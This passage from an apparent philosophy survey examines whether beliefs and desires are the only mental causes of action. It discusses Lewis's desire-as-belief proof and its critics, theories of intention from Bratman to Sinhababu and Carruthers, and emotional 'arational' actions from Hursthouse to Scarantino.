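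Gregory points out that conflicting desires need not be contradictory beliefs, since there can be a reason to smoke and another reason not to. This does not account for a smoker who wants to smoke but thinks there is no reason to. However, that example challenges the theory that *all* desires represent reasons. Values could still be besires even if cravings are not, since a person can crave a cigarette without valuing smoking.

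### Lewis's proof

Lewis tried to refute the idea that desire is belief in goodness by looking at how the two change when people learn things. He meant his argument to cover besires as well. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) quotes his remark that talk of "states that occupy a double role" is just another description of the same view.

The argument uses decision theory, in which beliefs and desires come in degrees. *Desire as belief II*, the 1996 sequel to Lewis's first paper, restates Hume's theory in these terms: actions serve our values according to our credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a "value" here is just how much a person desires something. Let A be "Meane gets the job", let C stand for credence and let V stand for value, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. If a rational person's desires are beliefs about what is good, then

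V(A) = C(A is good)

Someone who is 70% confident that Meane's appointment would be good should desire it to degree 0.7. Lewis's proof combines this equation with three assumptions:

1. The equation holds both before and after the person learns something.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how much the person values A. Later writers call this *invariance*.
3. A rational person who learns something rules out the possibilities it excludes and keeps the remaining ones in the same proportions.

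Suppose the person learns that Meane has got the job. Their credence that the appointment is good becomes C(A is good | A), which is the credence they previously gave to its being good on the supposition that it happens. By the first assumption, this is now how much they value A. By invariance, it is also how much they valued A before, which was C(A is good). So

C(A is good | A) = C(A is good)

A and "A is good" must be independent, meaning that learning whether Meane gets the job must not change how confident the person is that the appointment would be good. The two must stay independent whatever else the person learns.

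Beliefs and desires don't account for every mental cause of action. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that Meane will get the job and 1/2 that this would be good, and you treat the two as independent. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
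| Meane does not get it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that the appointment would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But it is still 1/2 on the supposition that Meane gets the job, because the first two rows remain equal. The equation now requires you to value the appointment at 2/3, but together with invariance it also requires you to value it at 1/2, so you can't meet both requirements.

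The effect would be larger if your colleague had told you that A and "A is good" were not both true. Your credence that the appointment would be good would then be 1/3, but on the supposition that it happens it would be 0. Hájek and Pettit point out that the gap between these credences can be so large that it doesn't help to require only that desire be nearly equal, or proportional, to belief in goodness.

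Lewis concluded that the equation must be rejected, because the rule for learning from evidence is too well established to give up. His 1988 proof used a more general rule that also covers uncertain evidence, and he later called that proof "needlessly complicated". Both versions of the proof are about rational people. Neither affects an anti-Humean who holds only that evaluative beliefs sometimes lead to action, without specifying how strong the resulting desire must be, because that view does not include the equation.

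### Replies to the proof

The most vulnerable premise is invariance. If a wise committee makes the appointment, the news that Meane has got the job is evidence that the choice was good, and you would naturally come to value it more. If the committee had tossed a coin, the news would not be evidence about whether the choice was good, and you would have no reason to change your mind. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, generalise this point and conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound". They argue that invariance is plausible only when A and "A is good" are independent, whereas the contradiction arises only when they are correlated.

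Bradley and List also show how someone could keep both the equation and invariance. The person treats plain facts and facts about value as independent, applies the equation only to plain facts, and learns only plain facts. For example, news that another candidate has withdrawn could change the odds that Meane gets the job without affecting whether that would be good. The colleague's report that at least one of the two is true mixes fact and value, so this approach excludes it. The equation is therefore consistent in some cases, but this is a narrow defence, because people often learn what is good from what happens.

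Lewis argued for invariance by considering complete possibilities, which specify everything about a world, including what is good in it. Nothing is left to find out about such a world, so learning that it is actual should not change its value. Bradley and List reply that facts can change how people rank even complete worlds. A decathlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres might prefer a world whose standard of athletic excellence favours jumpers. On learning that they will run an excellent 100 metres, they might prefer one whose standard favours sprinters.

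In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson object to invariance for a different reason. In the decision theory that Lewis used, a proposition's value can measure how welcome the news of its truth would be. Once you know that Meane has the job, hearing it again is not news, so the proposition's value should fall to that of something already certain.

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that this is only a choice of scale. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, one worth +1 and the other −1, so you expect 0 on average. You then learn that the bad one has happened. It is still worth −1 on the old scale, but it is worth 0 if you reset the zero to the value you now expect. Neither scale is more correct than the other, just as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is a good answer to the point about news, since Lewis could keep the old scale, but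 it doesn't answer Bradley and List, who think that learning facts can change how much the outcomes themselves are worth to a person.

Another way out is to change the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that the value of A should equal the credence that A is good *given that A is true*:

V(A) = C(A is good | A)

In the example this is 1/2 both before and after your colleague speaks, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis argued that Price's equation, which he did not claim to refute, amounts to wanting things in proportion to how likely they make an objectively good outcome. On Campbell's reconstruction in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), rational people who began with the same credences and saw the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis thought few anti-Humeans would accept this. Campbell replies that they need not accept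 it, because the standard of goodness could differ from person to person.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. If the original equation is true, the credence that A is good must always equal the credence that something good happens given A. In that case "A is good" is not a proposition that can be true or false independently of A, and the four rows of the table misdescribe it. But Lewis had argued earlier that no general rule can supply propositions whose credences always match conditional credences. Campbell concedes that Lewis could use this earlier result as a new argument against the equation, though he thinks the result is disputed.

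Hájek and Pettit instead let the meaning of "A is good" vary with the judge's state of mind. For example, "it is good that Meane gets the job" might mean "I approve of Meane's getting the job". If so, when your colleague's news changes your attitudes, it also changes what would make the sentence true. The 2/3 in the example is your credence in what the sentence used to mean, and your desire no longer has to match it.

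Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since for any desire, one can usually find some proposition that the person believes to the same degree. Hájek and Pettit answer that the shifting proposition need not be arbitrary, because several established ethical theories imply one. For instance, if the right act is the one that would do the most good by the agent's own estimates, what counts as right shifts with those estimates. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but if calling something good only reports one's approval of it, the approval may be a desire the person already had, and a Humean can say that this desire causes the action.

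A simpler fault of the equation is that it ignores how good things are. You might be certain that a free coffee would be good and only 60% confident that a new job would be, yet want the job far more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If the coffee is worth 1 and the job would be worth either 50 or nothing, their expected values are 1 and 0.6 × 50 = 30. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this view, because it leaves open whether a belief about goodness or a separate desire moves the person.

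Bradley and Stefánsson agree that expected goodness is the better measure, and they argue that any version of Lewis's equation with only two levels of goodness fails even without invariance. They can reconcile Broome's thesis with decision theory only if the content of propositions about value is not fixed. *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) shows that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

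Lewis's simple equation is therefore probably false, but this helps the Humean only a little. It leaves open whether your belief that Meane's appointment would be good can move you to vote for it without a desire. If it can, the Humean model is wrong that action requires a desire, but the cause is still a belief.

Besires do not clearly provide a third kind of cause. A besire represents how things are and changes with the evidence, but it also sets an end and disposes a person to pursue it, so it is both a belief and a desire by the usual definitions. If besires exist, Hume was wrong to think that belief and desire are always separate, but it does not follow that anything other than belief and desire causes action. The only account of valuing that could support that conclusion is Bratman's, which explains valuing in terms of policies, a kind of intention, and it does so only if intentions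 are more than beliefs and desires.

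## Whether intentions are a third cause

Whether Bratman's policies add a further cause of action depends on what intentions are in general. People can be settled on doing something long before they act. For example, a man may intend to review a book he hasn't opened.

Cases like this led Davidson to change his mind. In 1963 he held that stating someone's intention just describes what they are doing in terms of the belief and desire behind it. But the reviewer hasn't done anything yet, so there is no action to describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Davidson later identified an intention with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable. However, people can intend to do what they judge to be worse. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit and still decide to go on smoking.

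Some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, deny that intention is a mental state. On Thompson's view, someone who intends to walk home is already on the way to doing so, even if they have barely begun. If that is right, intention fails the first test for an exception, because it is not a mental cause. But suppose someone intends to take the shortest route home and makes a wrong turn. They are no longer on the shortest route, and it is hard to explain why their walk is a failed attempt to take it without mentioning a state of mind.

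### Bratman on plans

Bratman made the best-known case that intention is a state of its own in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He describes three features of intentions:

- They control conduct. When the time comes, a person who intends to do something normally does it.
- They resist reconsideration. The person tends not to reopen the question unless something new comes up.
- They feed further planning. The person works out how to do what they intend, and fits other plans around it.

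Bratman's example is a trip to Tanner library. Suppose a student wants to go there at noon more than she wants to do anything else. She might still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert, and when noon comes she may go on deliberating instead of setting out. If she had decided on the library, she would have stopped considering the concert and started looking at bus times. Her desire for the library could be equally strong in both cases, so Bratman concludes that being settled on an action involves more than wanting it most.

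Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, also argues that a person's intentions must be consistent with one another in a way that desires need not be. He can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend to do both. People use intentions to coordinate their actions over time and with one another, and a plan that can't be carried out is no use for this. However, this difference doesn't show that intentions are a separate kind of cause. A Humean can say that certain desires have to be consistent because the person is relying on them to make plans.

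On Bratman's view, people can also do something intentionally without intending to do it. An ambidextrous player tries to hit a target in each of two video games, knowing that the machines are linked so that hitting both is impossible. If the player hits the first target through skill, they hit it intentionally. But they treated the two targets alike, so if they intended to hit the first, they also intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to have both intentions. Since it was sensible to try for both, Bratman concludes that the player intended neither hit. In his 1987 book he says that a "guiding desire" directs such attempts. Intentions may therefore not directly cause everything people do on purpose, but the completeness claim is false if they directly cause any of it.

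### Resolutions against present desire

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton discusses resolutions, which are intentions that people form because they expect to be tempted. Suppose a smoker wants to give up soon, but would always rather smoke the cigarette in front of her than refuse it. Smoking one more is compatible with giving up soon. If she acts on her strongest desire each time, she will never stop, yet some people with desires like hers do.

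A Humean can explain this by adding a desire. If the smoker resolves to stop on 1 March and strongly wants to keep her resolutions, smoking her first cigarette that day would frustrate that desire. A Humean can instead add beliefs. The smoker might come to think that she will quit for good if she refuses this cigarette and will never quit if she smokes it. Holton replies that the first explanation makes her desire to be resolute look like a fetish, and that the beliefs in the second are hard to justify, since many people quit only after several attempts.

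Holton's main objection is that both explanations misdescribe what keeping a resolution is like. They treat it as a stronger desire overcoming a weaker one, but it usually feels like an effort against the stronger desire. He concludes that an intention can directly move someone to act, even after the desire that led to it has gone. If so, the completeness claim is false, even if the necessity claim is true.

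How the effort feels is weak evidence about its cause. Holton accepts that choosing between two desirable dishes on a menu can feel like a struggle too, though he thinks it feels different. The effort of refusing a cigarette might come from keeping one's attention off it. Holton describes experiments that fit this, in which Walter Mischel and colleagues let children ring a bell to get one cookie at once or wait and get two. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, and many of those who did wait covered their eyes, sang or made up games. On Sinhababu's theory, hiding a cookie weakens the pull of the desire for it.

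That theory less obviously explains why seeing the *two* cookies should also make waiting harder. Holton thinks that seeing them led the children to reconsider. A Humean can answer that it made them want a cookie immediately, and that ringing the bell was the quickest way to get one. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

Holton adds that people keep resolutions by using willpower, which he compares to a muscle that tires. He cites experiments in which people who had resisted chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle, but later large-scale replication attempts have found little or no effect. Even if willpower exists, it is an ability and not a state with its own aim, so it might help an intention to prevail without being a further motive.

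In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton treats a resolution as an intention to do something, paired with a second-order intention that protects the first from temptation. Alida Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. A smoker who is losing her intention not to smoke may equally lose her intention to stick to it. So another intention can't be enough to keep a resolution firm.

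### Ridge's extra desire

Humeans have tried to explain intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. In "Humean Intentions" (1998), Michael Ridge includes in the combination a desire not to deliberate any more about whether to do the intended action unless new, relevant information comes to light. The student who has decided on the library has this desire, and the one still thinking about the concert does not. If the first student notices herself weighing up the concert again, this desire leads her to stop.

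Sinhababu shares Ridge's aim but rejects the extra desire. Desires direct people's attention to whatever might satisfy or frustrate them, so someone who wanted not to deliberate would monitor their own thoughts and look for ways to cut them off. People do this occasionally, when time is short and they tell themselves to stop second-guessing. Usually they just stop thinking about the matter once they have decided. Sinhababu also points out that a person with nothing better to do might not care whether they deliberate further. On Ridge's account, that person would have no intention, however firmly they had made up their mind.

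Bratman's own view partly supports the first of these objections. He emphasises that people often keep an intention out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it.

Ridge could reply that a mere disposition to stop deliberating need not make anyone monitor their thoughts. Tolvanen (2019) notes in *Intentions in tension* that Ridge works with a thin notion of desire as a disposition, while Sinhababu's notion includes much more. But this reply makes the reduction less of an achievement. If any disposition to bring something about counts as a desire, then Bratman's intentions are already desires and don't need to be broken down into parts.

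### Sinhababu's three conditions

Sinhababu's own account does without the extra desire. A person intends an outcome if there is some behaviour and some situation such that:

1. The person desires the outcome.
2. They believe that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the outcome more likely.
3. If they believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause them to start the behaviour without further practical reasoning.

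For the student, the outcome is being at the library, the situation is noon, and the behaviour is catching a bus. She meets all three conditions if she has decided to go to the library. If she is still torn between the library and the concert, she meets only the first two, because at noon she would still have to make up her mind. On this account, her intention is the desire itself, placed so that it will lead to action. The situation can also be the present one, so the account covers current actions as well as plans.

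The second condition requires only that the behaviour make the outcome more likely. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line in the last second expects to miss but still intends the ball to go in.

Sinhababu then explains Bratman's three features one at a time. He says intentions control conduct because desires do so when combined with beliefs about means. Bratman argued that a strongest desire might not be enough to make the student set out, but Sinhababu never claimed that it was enough without a suitable belief. This reply is insufficient on its own, since the undecided student also knows how to get to the library. The third condition distinguishes her from the student who has decided.

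Resistance to reconsideration covers two things. First, people don't keep reopening their decisions. Sinhababu thinks this needs little explanation, because people don't keep reopening their beliefs either. Second, people who intend one thing rarely make plans that conflict with it. He explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. Suppose that at 8 a.m. Mike has no wish to go to Tanner but believes that at noon he will form an intention to go, and will go. He won't make other plans for noon, just as he won't plan to issue a papal bull then, since he doesn't expect to be pope. Mike doesn't yet intend to go, so his belief is enough to rule out the other plans. People who intend something usually believe they will do it, and this belief has the same effect.

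If this is right, the more firmly a person expects to act on an intention, the more firmly it should exclude others. Sinhababu describes Tanya, who changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on the way to the bar. Each time, her expectation about what she will drink changes too. Her intention to accept an excellent job is much firmer, and so is her belief that she will accept it. People can even have inconsistent intentions, as when Tim intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven. Sinhababu thinks this is as rare as holding contradictory beliefs, and for the same reason.

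The remaining feature of intentions is that they lead to further planning. Sinhababu attributes this to desire's effect on attention. Wanting to go to Tanner makes the student think about how to get there. She realizes that a bus would take her there, and this belief combines with her desire to produce an intention to catch the bus.

### Susie changes her mind

Sinhababu takes intentions to be made of desires, so he expects a person's intentions to change when their desires do, even if they learn nothing new. His example is Susie, who intends to break up with Robert tonight. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. But when she sees him and feels his hands in her hair, she decides that he is worth it, even though he steals her money to buy cocaine. Seeing him and feeling his touch have strengthened her desire for him without giving her any new information.

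The same idea explains why some intentions last longer than others. A man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may abandon the plan after one because he is no longer hungry. A politician's intention to establish universal health care can survive years of setbacks if the desire behind it doesn't depend on mood or appetite. Sinhababu thinks Bratman has no comparable explanation.

This shows that desires affect how stable intentions are, but not that intentions are desires. Bratman said only that people are *disposed* not to reconsider, and a strong enough desire could overcome that disposition. Holton would call Susie weak-willed if she had made a resolution to leave Robert that was meant to guard against his charm.

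Susie's case is also a problem for the third condition. Before the evening, she is supposed to intend to leave Robert. Whether she meets the condition depends on what she would do if she believed the moment to leave had come. But when it does come, she reconsiders and stays, so the condition seems to imply that she never intended to leave. Sinhababu could reply that her belief would have been enough if she hadn't also seen and touched Robert, but she would hardly have had that belief without seeing and touching him. He acknowledges a general difficulty with conditions of this "if... would" form and does not know how to rephrase his own. Tolvanen, who defends him against several older arguments, also criticises this part of the account.

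### Bridget and the belief that one is acting

Kieran Setiya has two further objections to reducing intentions to beliefs and desires. One rests on the claim that people who do something intentionally know they are doing it. More exactly, they believe they are doing it, or are more confident of this than they would otherwise be, or are doing it by means of something else that meets one of these conditions. A man who clenches his fist on purpose believes he is clenching it. But he could want something, and believe that clenching his fist would bring it about, without believing he is clenching it. Setiya concludes that the belief-desire model leaves something out.

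Sinhababu answers that people infer what they are doing. They know what they intend and that they generally do what they intend, and desire prompts the inference by drawing their attention to the action. Someone writing a paper might be kicking the wall in time to music without noticing until a colleague on the other side thumps back. The writer knows about the writing because they want to finish the paper, but no desire draws their attention to the kicking.

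Setiya objects that people can fail to draw an inference, whereas he thinks people acting intentionally necessarily have this knowledge. Sinhababu argues that they can lack it, using the case of Bridget, a fidgety girl who often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard falsely tells her that he has enchanted her so that if she ever intends to bounce, she will stop moving and only seem to herself to be bouncing. She is 99% sure this is true. The wizard then summons a demon that eats anyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget starts to bounce on purpose to save her life, and infers that there is only a 1% chance that she is bouncing. Without the intention, she would have been confident that she was bouncing.

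Setiya anticipated cases in which people are better at something when they do it automatically. He proposed comparing the person's confidence with what it would be if they had no intention and their automatic behaviour were shut down. By that standard, Bridget's 1% confidence is still an increase. Sinhababu replies that no such shutdown would have occurred, since without the intention she would have gone on bouncing. The example is far-fetched, but Setiya's claim is about what must be true in every case, so one possible exception is enough to refute it.

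Even if Setiya were right, what is missing would be a belief, which the completeness claim allows. Marušić and Schwenkler go further in *Intending is Believing*, arguing that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Their view would challenge the idea that desire is needed to move people, but it would not add a third kind of state. Bridget's case is a problem for their view too, since she intends to bounce while believing that she almost certainly isn't bouncing.

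Setiya also objects that people choose which reasons to act on. Sinhababu replies that a further desire can block the motives a person does not want to act on, which implies that this ability to choose is limited. He notes that people who sincerely want not to make racist or sexist decisions may still do so, because they can't block a motive they don't know about. People also can't adopt a reason at will. If Andy drinks whiskey for the taste, he couldn't drink it in order to reduce the amount of liquid in town, even if his friends offered him a hundred dollars to drink it for that reason. Choosing one's reasons seems to mean choosing among desires one already has, as the Humean would expect.

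### Carruthers on cold intentions

Peter Carruthers bases his case for a separate state on cognitive science. In *Decision-Making and Goals* (2025), he argues that the goals and intentions people form by making decisions are real, and distinct from both beliefs and affective desires, the kind that involve feeling. In *The Will*, he says that neuroscientists often study intentions under the name of prospective memory, or memory for things one plans to do, such as buying milk on the way home. He describes intentions as "cold", meaning they contain no feeling.

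To explain how a cold state can resist temptation, he gives the example of a student who plans to study for a test but feels like playing a video game. Prospective memory activates the goal of studying in the student's prefrontal cortex. This directs attention to relevant things, such as where the textbook is, and activates plans for movement. When the brain selects something to attend to or a movement to make, it also suppresses the competing options. The game therefore gets less attention, and the movements needed to play it become less likely.

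Feelings can also help. If the student values being strong-willed, remembering the plan can produce a felt desire to carry it out. Progress towards a goal feels good and obstacles feel bad, so the thought of an evening of gaming may become unpleasant once the student notices that it would prevent studying.

Carruthers argues that intentions have no strength of their own, although people's ability to carry them out varies. This ability grows as the prefrontal cortex matures, which is partly why adults find it easier than teenagers to stick to long-term goals, and it declines after a sleepless night. But he thinks much of what people call willpower is skill at changing the situation, looking elsewhere (as the children who covered their eyes did) or seeing the temptation differently.

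A Humean can accept that an intention sometimes works by producing a felt desire, since the intention is then an upstream cause. The effects of intentions on attention and movement are a more serious challenge, because they can occur without a felt desire in between. Sinhababu holds that desire has the same power to direct attention, so the two theories attribute the same effect to different states. Scientists find it useful to study prospective memory, but that doesn't show which theory is right, because the student might have stored a desire to pass the test and a belief that this evening is the time to study.

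Whether cold intentions are a third cause also depends on what counts as a desire. In Smith's broad sense, the student's goal of studying is a desire, and Carruthers has found something like Hume's calm passions. It is harder for Sinhababu to call the goal a desire, because he relies on feelings as evidence of desire. If cold intentions cause action directly and are not desires, they are a third cause.

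### What would show a separate effect

Both sides agree that intentions usually arise from desires and come with beliefs. They disagree about whether an intention has effects beyond the combined effects of those desires and beliefs. To find out, one would have to hold a person's desires and beliefs fixed and see whether having decided still affected what they did.

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. Fifty students moved a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. They were told to reach one in as few steps as possible, and they knew that random drift would sometimes push the figure off course. On the last trial, instead of drifting at random, the figure was pushed one square the other way as soon as the student first moved towards one restaurant, which left the other restaurant two steps nearer.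 Even so, 35 of the 50 students carried on to the restaurant they had first headed for. In 50 simulations, an agent that only maximised expected reward never did.

In a further experiment, people came to a crossroads where one path led to only one of two restaurants and the other, equally short, kept both within reach. After several steps, they tended to take the path that committed them. In a follow-up where the crossroads came at the start, people preferred to keep both options open. The simulated agent had no preference in either case. Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct mental state, and suggest that committing to a goal saves people the work of replanning and makes their actions easier to predict.

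The results show that people differ from the simulated agent, but that agent's only desire was to reach a restaurant efficiently, and it could recalculate the route without effort. A student might also want to finish what they had started or to avoid thinking the route through again. Since changing course would have saved only two steps, a mild desire of either kind would explain why most students carried on. Cheng and colleagues also report that people stuck to their first goal more when someone was watching, which suggests that a wish to look consistent plays some part.

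A better test would remove the desires and leave the intention in place. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to collect a free poster of a band on Friday, but by Friday she no longer likes the band. She feels no pleasure at the thought of the poster and wouldn't be disappointed if the shop had run out. She has told nobody about the plan and doesn't generally mind dropping plans. If she went to the shop anyway, and found another route when a street was closed, her intention would have moved her without a desire. Habit would be an unlikely explanation, because she had never made the trip before and she adapted her route. A Humean might suggest that she hadn't noticed her change of taste and still believed she wanted the poster, but then a mistaken belief about her desires would be moving her without the desire itself, which a Humean can't accept either.

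Another test would separate what people intend from what they expect. A man who has failed several times to stay sober at weddings may firmly intend not to drink at the next one, yet put his chances at 40%. If beliefs about future actions exclude conflicting plans, as Sinhababu holds, he should plan much like another man who gives himself the same chance of staying sober but has no such intention. If the intention itself excludes them, he should be more inclined than the other man to plan around staying sober, perhaps by offering to drive his friends home. A fair comparison would require that the two men want sobriety equally and care equally about keeping their word. Without independent measures of those desires, a Humean could always attribute any difference in planning to one of them.

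## Whether emotions and sentiments cause action directly

People usually form intentions before they act, but an emotion can move someone to act without a prior intention. Some emotional actions also seem to serve no purpose. In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse gave examples such as jumping for joy, rumpling someone's hair out of love, and covering one's face in shame in the dark. Two of her cases have become standard examples. Jane hates Joan and gouges out the eyes in Joan's photograph. John, whose wife has recently died, takes her clothes out of the closet and buries his face in them.

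Hursthouse called these "arational actions". According to Scarantino and Nielsen, she thought that most actions of this kind have three features:

1. The person does them intentionally.
2. The person does not do them for a reason, because they have no belief that the act is a means to something they value.
3. The person would not have done them without being in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse accepted that beliefs and desires explain much of what people do out of emotion. Someone who runs from a bull wants to survive and believes that running will help. For cases like Jane's, she considered two such explanations. Jane might want to express her hatred and believe that gouging the picture expresses it, or she might want pleasure and believe that gouging it will give her some. Hursthouse allowed that people sometimes act from such motives, but she thought that a person in a rage more often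 gives no thought to expressing anything and expects no enjoyment.

On Hursthouse's account, Jane lacked the relevant belief but simply wanted to gouge the picture. As with a bare urge to kick a door, a missing belief would count only against the necessity claim. But Hursthouse also remarks that being in the grip of the emotion "explains the action as much as anything else does". This threatens the completeness claim, which is false if hatred itself moved Jane's hands.

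### Wanting to do exactly this

Michael Smith answered in 1998 with a belief-desire pair that Hursthouse had not considered. Jane wants to gouge holes in the photograph and believes that she can do that by acting just as she is. This belief is minimal, but it could still affect what she does. If Jane noticed that she had picked up a picture of her sister by mistake, she would presumably stop.

Smith admitted that this explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying", because it doesn't show why anyone would want to damage a photograph. He attributed John's desire to grief, since a grieving person is by definition disposed to cry, to dwell on memories and to hold on to things that remind them of the dead. The desire and the belief explain why burying his face in the clothes was something John did, and not just something that happened to him. On this view, grief causes the action indirectly, by producing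 the desire.

Kovach and De Lancey (2005) objected that if grief by definition disposes people to do such things, it explains John's behaviour by itself and the desire is unnecessary. But an explanation can be good enough for most purposes and still leave out an intermediate cause. For example, a drought can explain a ruined harvest even if we don't mention that it ruined the harvest by drying out the soil.

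A more damaging objection to Smith's reply is that a Humean could give it whatever a person did. As with the man who kept his promise to visit a friend, there has to be some sign of the desire apart from the act. Jane might search the drawers for the photograph, feel frustrated if someone took it away, and look for another when she had finished with it. But a man who kicks a door as he walks past may show no such signs.

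Nicholas Bloom, who defends Davidson, argues that each of Hursthouse's cases either fits the belief-desire model or is unintentional. The kick might be unintentional, but Bloom would need evidence for this other than the lack of a belief-desire pair.

### Wishes, feelings and blocked impulses

In 2000, Peter Goldie tried to explain why Jane, who hates Joan, would want to attack a photograph of her. He thought that some desires are "primitively intelligible" in the light of an emotion, meaning that the emotion alone makes sense of them. Jane's hatred makes sense of her desire to scratch out Joan's eyes in this way, but it doesn't yet explain why she wants to scratch a photograph. Goldie proposed that "civilizing constraints" stop Jane from attacking Joan, so she only wishes to, which means that she desires it and imagines doing it. She then acts out the wish on the photograph.

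Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine the attack and stay in her chair. Goldie seems to need Smith's desire to damage the photograph as well to explain how the wish leads to tearing it. Goldie also conceded that someone who kicks a table in anger may not be acting out a wish, and that Hursthouse's explanation is probably right in that case. Another difficulty is that many emotional acts are not substitutes for anything. Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, gives the example of embracing someone out of sympathy, where the person is not holding back from a forbidden act they would prefer.

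Sabine Döring holds that emotions motivate action through their felt side, which she calls affect. Emotions also represent their objects as being a certain way. Fear represents something as dangerous, which gives the frightened person the end of avoiding it. Grief represents a death as a loss, but nothing can undo the loss, so John's grief gives him no end to pursue. Döring holds that the affect moves him anyway. If she is right, an emotion can directly cause an intentional action without being or containing a desire, and the completeness claim is false.

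However, grief may give John an end after all, because people can want what they know to be impossible, and John may well want his wife back. But he doesn't believe that holding her clothes will bring her back, so this desire does not supply the usual explanation. Scarantino and Nielsen raise a different problem, which is that many feelings don't move people to act. A person can feel the air from a ceiling fan in their hair and have no inclination to do anything. Döring doesn't explain why emotional feelings can motivate action when this one doesn't.

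Scarantino and Nielsen's own account starts from the psychologist Nico Frijda's idea that an emotion is a readiness for a certain kind of action. This readiness takes priority over other activities, interrupting them and persisting when something interrupts it. Each emotion has a general goal. In fear, the goal is to avoid a danger; in anger, to remove an obstacle that the person blames on someone; and in love, to be close to someone. Whether and how the person pursues the goal then depends on their ordinary abilities to plan and monitor their actions. For example, an angry man in a bar might pick up a bottle and aim it at his opponent's head, but reconsider if the opponent pulled out a gun.

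Some of Hursthouse's examples serve the emotion's goal. Rumpling someone's hair brings the two people physically closer. Jumping for joy shows that a person is ready to engage with others and can draw them in. A man who punches a hole in a wall in front of his opponent may frighten the opponent into backing down.

Other examples resemble what biologists call displacement behaviour, which animals show when something blocks what they are motivated to do. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories is motivated both to attack and to flee, but it starts digging instead. Kovach and De Lancey describe a lioness that attacks a tree trunk after her cub has bitten her. Similarly, Jane's values prevent her from attacking Joan, so she attacks a picture that stands for Joan. John can no longer be close to his wife, so he holds her clothes. Scarantino and Nielsen attribute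 John's action to the love that grief stirs up, since grief on its own tends to make people withdraw from the world. The object need not stand for anything, as when someone kicks a door after an upsetting call from their boss.

This account explains more of the variety in Hursthouse's list than an appeal to feeling does. The comparison with animals is less informative about causes, because biologists disagree about how displacement works. On one theory, blocked motivation spills over into other behaviour. On another, two conflicting motives suppress each other and release a third motive. Yet another theory attributes the behaviour to anxiety.

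Acts that serve an emotion's goal also seem less like exceptions to the Humean view than Scarantino and Nielsen suggest. If love gives a father the goal of being close to his daughter, and he ruffles her hair to achieve it, a Humean can say that he wants to be close to her and believes that ruffling her hair will bring them closer. In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip points out that beliefs and desires are supposed to do the very planning and monitoring that their account describes. Scarantino and Nielsen therefore need some reason to think that emotions motivate action differently from desires.

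### Two men and a tiger

Scarantino offers such a reason in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*. Two men, Regular Matt and Twin Matt, are visiting a circus after hours when a tiger escapes. They are alike in intelligence, eyesight, moral values and so on, but Regular Matt works in a bank and Twin Matt is a Delta Force marine whose training has stopped him feeling fear in dangerous situations. Both believe the tiger is dangerous and want to avoid danger. Both want to get away from it and believe running will achieve this, so both run.

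Twin Matt remembers where he came in, moves quickly towards that exit without sweating, and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he recalls a documentary's advice to stand still and not look at the tiger, and he follows it. Regular Matt trembles and sweats. He forgets the nearest exit, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger, and tramples a child as he runs in a random direction. He too reaches a locked door and remembers the documentary, but he can't bring himself to stand still. He climbs a small tree that is well within the tiger's reach.

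Scarantino concludes that beliefs and desires are never sufficient to cause an emotional action, because someone could have any proposed pair and still act without emotion. Scarantino and Nielsen apply the same argument to John by imagining a man who feels no grief but has a fetish for his dead wife's clothing. He could have the desire and belief that Smith attributes to John, and calmly roll around in the clothes. They also describe a man who shoots a dog that has attacked his daughter and keeps firing long after it is clearly dead. If he had wanted only to kill the dog, he should have stopped.

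The twin argument shows that something besides the shared belief and desire explains the trembling and sweating. Humeans can accept this, because people don't tremble or sweat on purpose. The difference that matters is in what the two men do intentionally, and the beliefs that help explain those actions also differ. Regular Matt thinks there are two tigers, and he can't remember where the exit is. His fear may have caused the mistake and the lapse of memory, but these then help explain where he runs, so to that extent his fear affects his action indirectly.

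A Humean has a harder time explaining what happens at the locked door, because both men now remember the advice to stand still but only one follows it. Either their desires differ in strength or Regular Matt's fear directly causes him to climb the tree.

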